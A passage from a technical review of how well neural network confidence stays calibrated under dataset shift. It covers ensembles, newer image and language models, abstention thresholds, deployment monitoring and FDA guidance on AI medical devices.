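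The evidence is weaker for calibration than for accuracy. Between ImageNet and its newly collected version, a straight line accounted for about 99% of the variation in error and in Brier score, but only 11% of the variation in a squared variant of ECE. Abe and colleagues found no clear relationship between clean and shifted ECE. On the newly collected CIFAR-10 images, some ensembles did better than single networks with similar clean ECE. Their appendix also gives the same regression figures for CINIC-10 and the newly collected CIFAR-10 set, so one of the two tables is probably a copying error.

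Some theory supports their view. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) analyses simplified networks in which the early layers are random and only the last layer learns. Under weak conditions, an infinite ensemble of such networks makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. Disagreement among the ensemble's members then measures the expected difference between one member's predictions and those of a larger network. It matches a Bayesian notion of uncertainty only under strong assumptions.

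Disagreement among an ensemble's members does not seem to be valuable in itself, because encouraging more of it can make the ensemble worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), a study of nearly 600 ensembles, training objectives that rewarded disagreement improved ensembles of very small networks but harmed ensembles of larger ones such as ResNet-18. Ensembles of stronger networks performed better even though their members disagreed less. Most of a large network's predictions are confident and correct, and forcing the members to differ damages those predictions most.

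*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) sums up this line of research as showing that ensembling raises accuracy and that more accurate models tend to have better uncertainty estimates. But Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network was accurate and still badly calibrated, so a larger network that matches an ensemble's accuracy will not necessarily match its calibration.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because Fort and colleagues compared ensembles with other ways of averaging, while Abe and colleagues compared them with larger single networks. Averaging different functions can be better than averaging similar ones, even if a large enough single network might learn much of what the average provides.

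### The double-width control

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles did better simply because they were larger. They doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in their plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. Under medium to strong corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals. They took this as evidence that size alone did not explain the ensembles' good calibration.

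This does not necessarily contradict Abe and colleagues, because the two tests differ. Ovadia and colleagues chose a width in advance, while Abe and colleagues looked for a single network that matched the ensemble on clean data. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, but an ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as a single original network. If the wider network did not match the ensemble on clean images, Abe and colleagues' account would not predict a match on corrupted ones.

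The 20-layer ResNet in the 2019 study is also much smaller than a ResNet-18, with roughly 270,000 weights compared to about 11 million. Since rewarding disagreement helped only small networks, disagreement may have mattered more in the 2019 ensembles than in those of Abe and colleagues.

The studies also tested different kinds of shift. Ovadia and colleagues used artificial corruptions, while Abe and colleagues focused mainly on new photographs. In their appendix, Abe and colleagues report less consistent results for artificial corruptions. In a few cases, such as one architecture under the strongest noise, disagreement did rise well beyond what member uncertainty would predict. Strong corruption also made single networks' performance on clean data a poorer guide to their performance on shifted data, although the results for ensembles and single networks still overlapped heavily.

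The width control therefore shows that doubling one small network was not enough, but does not rule out a larger or better-designed network. Abe and colleagues make a strong case that a single network can match an ensemble's accuracy and Brier score on new photographs. Neither study settles whether a network that matches an ensemble on clean data would also match its ECE under severe corruption, where the 2019 ensembles had their clearest advantage. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model, because training a single network to perform as well is not always straightforward.

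### Real-world shifts and fine-tuned models

Seligmann and colleagues moved from artificial corruption to WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts come from real applications. For the five classification tasks below, they took networks already trained on other data and continued training them on the new task, which is called fine-tuning. The ensembles had four or five members.

| Task | Shifted data | Single-network ECE | Ensemble ECE |
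|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs | New camera locations | 0.140 | 0.019 |
| Land use in satellite images | Different years, worst region | 0.526 | 0.271 |
| Genetic treatments in images of cells | New experimental batches | 0.262 | 0.071 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | 0.353 | 0.349 |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | New reviewers | 0.067 | 0.058 |

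On the three image tasks, ensembling cut calibration error by about half or more. It usually also helped Bayesian methods. On the animal photographs, an ensemble of dropout networks lowered ECE from 0.138 to 0.014, and an ensemble of networks with variational inference on the last layer lowered it from 0.097 to 0.015. Overall, these combinations were only slightly better than ordinary ensembles. Averaging could also overcorrect. On the same photographs, it changed another Bayesian method from overconfident by 0.052 to underconfident by 0.046.

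The cell image results also fit Abe and colleagues' claim about accuracy. Single networks fell from 10.5% accuracy on familiar experimental batches to 8.3% on new ones, and ensembles fell from 15.6% to 12.2%. Both lost about a fifth of their accuracy, so the ensembles did better on the new batches mainly because they had started higher.

On the two text tasks, ensembling barely helped. On the worst group of comments, single networks were 42.0% accurate and ensembles 41.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing, yet mean confidence was about 77% for both. All members of an ensemble start from the same pre-trained weights. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that this is largely why ensembling helped so little, because the members stay close together during fine-tuning and reach the same solution, so their predictions differ too little for averaging to change much.

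Other work makes this plausible. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that fine-tuning the language model BERT with different random seeds usually leaves the weights close to where they started, and that ensembling the resulting models brings only a marginal gain. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) found a similar result when fine-tuning a pre-trained network to predict brain activity. Different seeds changed the weights in almost unrelated directions, but the resulting changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.93.

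A shared start cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the image ensembles also started from one pre-trained network, with only the last layers initialised differently, and they still improved greatly. Shorter training doesn't seem to be the reason either, since the comments task had 84,000 weight updates and the animal task 97,000. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, so the failure may be specific to that model. A cleaner test would use language models trained separately from scratch, such as the Pythia and DataDecide families in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), whose members differ only in their random seed.

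The alternatives to ensembling also had drawbacks on text. Variational inference on the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group of comments from 42% to 54%, but increased ECE on the Amazon reviews from 0.067 to 0.154. SWAG reduced ECE on the worst group from 0.353 to 0.197, but raised it from 0.012 to 0.152 over all comments. It lowered mean confidence by about 14 points on the worst group and about 20 points overall, so it reduced confidence most on comments where the original confidence was nearly right.

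## Whether the findings hold for newer models, and what they mean for deployment

For photographs, the 2019 study used ResNets trained only on the data for their task. Many later image models are pre-trained on much larger collections, and some use different architectures. Several of these models lose calibration more slowly under shift on ordinary photographs. But when researchers adapted newer models to specialised images, such as skin lesions and satellite scenes, calibration again worsened under shift as it had in the 2019 study.

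### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families on clean, corrupted and newly collected photographs. As in Ovadia et al., ECE generally rose as the corruption got stronger. It rose more slowly for the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions, the sliding pattern detectors in a ResNet. The Vision Transformer processes patches of an image much as a language model processes words, and MLP-Mixer uses only simple fully connected layers. Minderer and colleagues argued that for models like these, lost accuracy under shift probably matters more in practice than lost calibration.

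Minderer and colleagues qualified the 2019 conclusion that good calibration on clean data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues had compared correction methods on the same network. Minderer and colleagues compared architectures and found that the models that best combined accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also did so under several natural shifts.

They suspected that architecture explained much of the difference between model families. Increasing one ResNet's pre-training data from 1.3 million to 300 million images left its ECE at about 0.018 after temperature scaling. But they measured this on clean images, so pre-training may still help under shift.

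Later results suggest that dataset shift affects the calibration of newer models differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones. The newer models were underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. On the newly collected version of ImageNet, the newer models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

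The fall in ECE comes from two errors that offset each other. Suppose a network has 88% accuracy and 80% mean confidence on clean images, and blur cuts these to 70% and 72%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 2, although the network makes many more mistakes. Temperature scaling would remove the gap on clean images by raising mean confidence to 88%. If the same temperature raised confidence on the blurred images to 81%, the gap there would grow from 2 points to 11.

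Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 compared with no correction at the fourth of five corruption strengths, and by 0.034 at the fifth. Whether to use it on a single image network therefore depends on whether the network is overconfident or underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on corrupted photographs in 2019 because the networks tested then were overconfident from the start.

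Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned several architectures on about 10,000 images of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. This time ECE rose with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the stability on ImageNet came from training rather than architecture, particularly from pre-training on large numbers of similar images. They did not vary the pre-training separately, so their explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

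### Ensembles of pre-trained models

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test on real-world shifts, supports both pre-training and ensembles as ways to improve calibration. It covered 420 models trained on eight tasks, and the shifts included new scanners for mammograms, different staining of tissue samples and new locations for wildlife cameras. Fine-tuned foundation models (large networks pre-trained for general use) were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. A further test indicated that this gain came from pre-training, not from the models' larger size.

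Ensembles of three fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, while applying it after averaging gave better calibration on clean ones. The likely reason is that an average of calibrated members tends to be underconfident on clean images, which offsets some of the overconfidence caused by shift.

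For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues found a less demanding method, which was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the clean images used to fit the temperature. Adding about one texture image for every ten ordinary ones improved calibration under shift, even for medical scans. But it often worsened calibration on clean images, and for ensembles it frequently worsened calibration on shifted images too.

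Improving calibration under shift often worsens calibration on clean data. An engineer who expects mostly familiar inputs might reasonably prioritize calibration on clean data instead.

### Satellite images under cloud

Pre-training on relevant images does not guarantee reliable confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Some were pre-trained on satellite or aerial images and others on everyday photographs. The researchers kept each encoder fixed, trained a single classification layer on top, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

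Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, which covered the whole scene. A person might not recognise the land through complete cloud either, but almost every model became heavily overconfident when its confidence should have fallen close to chance.

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, made no useful difference. At the middle cloud strength, it changed the average ECE of the encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images from 0.400 to 0.403. These encoders were more overconfident under shift than the ones pre-trained on everyday photographs. Their internal representation of an image changed less when cloud or noise covered it, which may have given the last layer too little signal of the shift. Lehmann and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, because the two groups also differ in architecture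 and size.

Averaging five classifiers improved calibration only partly and sometimes worsened it. For one encoder, it lowered ECE by 0.026 at the middle cloud strength but raised it by 0.027 at the strongest. The five classifiers were separate last layers on one shared encoder, which makes them closer to the last-layer methods that did poorly in 2019 than to a full deep ensemble. The result is therefore weak evidence against training whole networks separately. A Gaussian-process classifier on the same encoders roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

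Calibration on clean images also gave almost no indication of which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This need not contradict Minderer and colleagues, because their models differed widely in quality, while the satellite encoders were mostly close together on clean images. Such small differences are a poor basis for choosing a model for bad conditions.

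### Language models

Shifted data is harder to identify for general language models than for a digit classifier, where a tester can say exactly which images are clean and which are shifted. Language models' training data covers a large part of the public internet, and developers rarely publish all of it, so a tester often cannot tell whether a question is new to the model. The training data may contain the answers to the test. When models give free-form answers, there is also no fixed list of classes to separate shifted data from out-of-class data.

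Researchers can instead vary the difficulty of the questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 to state how likely their answers were to be right. The models' average confidence was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%.

In one of their tests, models estimated a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and gave the probability that the estimate was within a set number of years. US life tables supplied the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence fell far too little as the task got harder, much as it did for image networks under increasing corruption. Models trained to reason at length before answering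 were much better calibrated on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

Researchers can test the effect of shift more clearly when they know what data a model was trained on to state its confidence. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for confidence that matched its accuracy. The model estimated its confidence before working on each problem and again after answering. The researchers then tested the second estimate on other kinds of questions.

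| Question set | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.028 |
| Graduate-level science | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.093 |
| Trivia | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.082 |
| Short, difficult factual questions | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.296 |

The training improved calibration on all four sets, so some of what the model learned carried over. But ECE was about three times as high on science and trivia as on mathematics, and about ten times as high on the difficult factual questions.

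A low rate of guessing is not evidence of good calibration, because a model that usually declines when it does not know the answer could still be overconfident about the answers it does give. A model that answers every question could be perfectly calibrated if it gave 5% confidence to answers that were right 5% of the time. The figures from Michael and colleagues may not describe the models in use in late 2026.

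### Acting on confidence

The simplest use of confidence is abstention. In the earlier example of 100 images, a program acts on its answer when confidence is above 0.9 and refers the image to a person otherwise. That threshold makes sense if a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a referral. In general, if an error costs *C* times as much as a referral, acting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C < 1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{C}$$

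where *p* is the true probability that the answer is right. With *C* = 10, the threshold is 0.9. The table counts each referral as 1 unit of cost and assumes that the person who receives it always answers correctly.

| | Clean | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the program acts on | 60 | 50 |
| Errors among them | 3 | 15 |
| Images referred to a person | 40 | 50 |
| Total cost of the rule | 70 | 200 |
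| Cost of referring everything | 100 | 100 |

On clean images, the rule costs less than having a person check everything, but after the shift it costs twice as much. Staff would see only ten more referrals per hundred images, which gives little warning that errors have risen fivefold. A stricter threshold would not help, because the program gives the same confidence of 0.95 to the 35 right answers and the 15 wrong ones.

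Recalibration can correct a confidence threshold, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones given the same confidence. When Lehmann and colleagues discarded the least confident 10% of answers on satellite images, accuracy improved less as the images became more corrupted, and eventually not at all.

Accuracy can matter more than calibration when models differ only slightly in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared the penalties two ResNets incurred when they were allowed to abstain. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model incurred a lower penalty as long as it abstained on no more than 70% of cases. This comparison does not cover dataset shifts that raise ECE by 0.2 or 0.4.

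### A test on medical images

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan et al., 2026) tested abstention on photographs from inside the digestive tract. The researchers trained an ensemble of five ResNets to distinguish abnormal findings, such as polyps and inflammation, from normal anatomy. They used 837 images of one resolution for training and 5,909 images of other resolutions for testing, as a stand-in for a change of equipment.

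| | Random split | New resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy on the most confident 25% | 100% | 85.2% |
| ECE | 0.015 | 0.172 |

Abstention still helped after the shift, but most of the remaining errors were the dangerous kind, abnormal images classified as normal. In the quarter of images on which the ensemble was most confident, it correctly classified 98.5% of the normal images but only 61.1% of the abnormal ones. These rates imply roughly 220 errors in about 1,480 images, with more than 200 of them on abnormal images. A clinic that relied on the program alone for these cases would miss nearly four in ten of the abnormal ones.

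Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues then fitted a new temperature using labelled images from the shifted data. This cut ECE from 0.172 to 0.036, but the ensemble got no better at telling abnormal images from normal ones. Given one random image of each kind, it still rated the abnormal one as more likely to be abnormal only about 72% of the time. Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but it was still a poor classifier, so calibration alone did not make its decisions safe.

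The ensemble added little here. Its accuracy, averaged over every possible share of accepted cases, was 0.786, compared with 0.779 using a single network's confidence.

The study has important limits. The researchers used stored images, and no doctor or patient used the system. The shifted test also had a much smaller training set than the random split, which probably caused some of the decline. Image resolution may also be linked to the type of finding or the device.

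### Checking confidence in use

An operator without labels can use mean confidence to estimate accuracy as long as the model stays calibrated, because the two are then equal. If a shift destroys calibration, mean confidence may hardly change, as in the 100-image example, so the operator has to check calibration itself.

Checking calibration requires correct answers for recent inputs. Referred cases supply some, because a person has examined them, but they can't be used to measure errors among the answers the program acted on. The operator also needs people to review a random sample of those answers. A sample of 50 would be enough to detect the failure in the example, since a calibrated program would make two or three errors at confidence 0.95 and this one makes 15. Detecting smaller changes takes more labels. At an accuracy near 60%, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage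 points, and halving that margin takes a sample of 400.

The extra resources that ensembles need are more predictable. Five members take about five times the training, storage and computation of one network, but they can run in parallel, so answers need not take five times as long. There is good evidence that the benefit justifies these extra resources for separately trained image classifiers, and for the fine-tuned image models in the tests by Seligmann and Roschewitz and their colleagues. The endoscopy result and the weak results on text and on satellite images show why an operator should first measure the benefit on data like that expected in use.

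### Safety research and regulation

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) treated calibration as a matter of human oversight. They placed it under "monitoring", one of four research areas they proposed, and argued that people supervising a model need to know when to trust it and when to override it, or they may cede too much control. They said calibration is harder on data unlike the training data, and suggested teaching models to express uncertainty in language and to attach confidence to free-form answers. The language-model studies above have the same aims.

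Hendrycks and colleagues listed detecting anomalous inputs as a separate problem. A detector can warn an operator about an unusual input even when the classifier's confidence stays high. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on an encoder's internal representation rather than its confidence, though they have not tested whether this works better.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI. In January 2025, it published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which gives recommendations on managing these devices throughout their use and applying to market them. In February 2026, the FDA still listed this draft among the guidances it planned to finalise. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which covers changes that manufacturers plan in advance,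 is already final, and its current version dates from August 2025.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA also asked for public comment on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. It wanted practical ways to identify and manage "performance drift", including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The FDA noted that current evaluation methods are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions, according to a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Tracking a device's confidence would not solve this problem without fresh labels to check it against.
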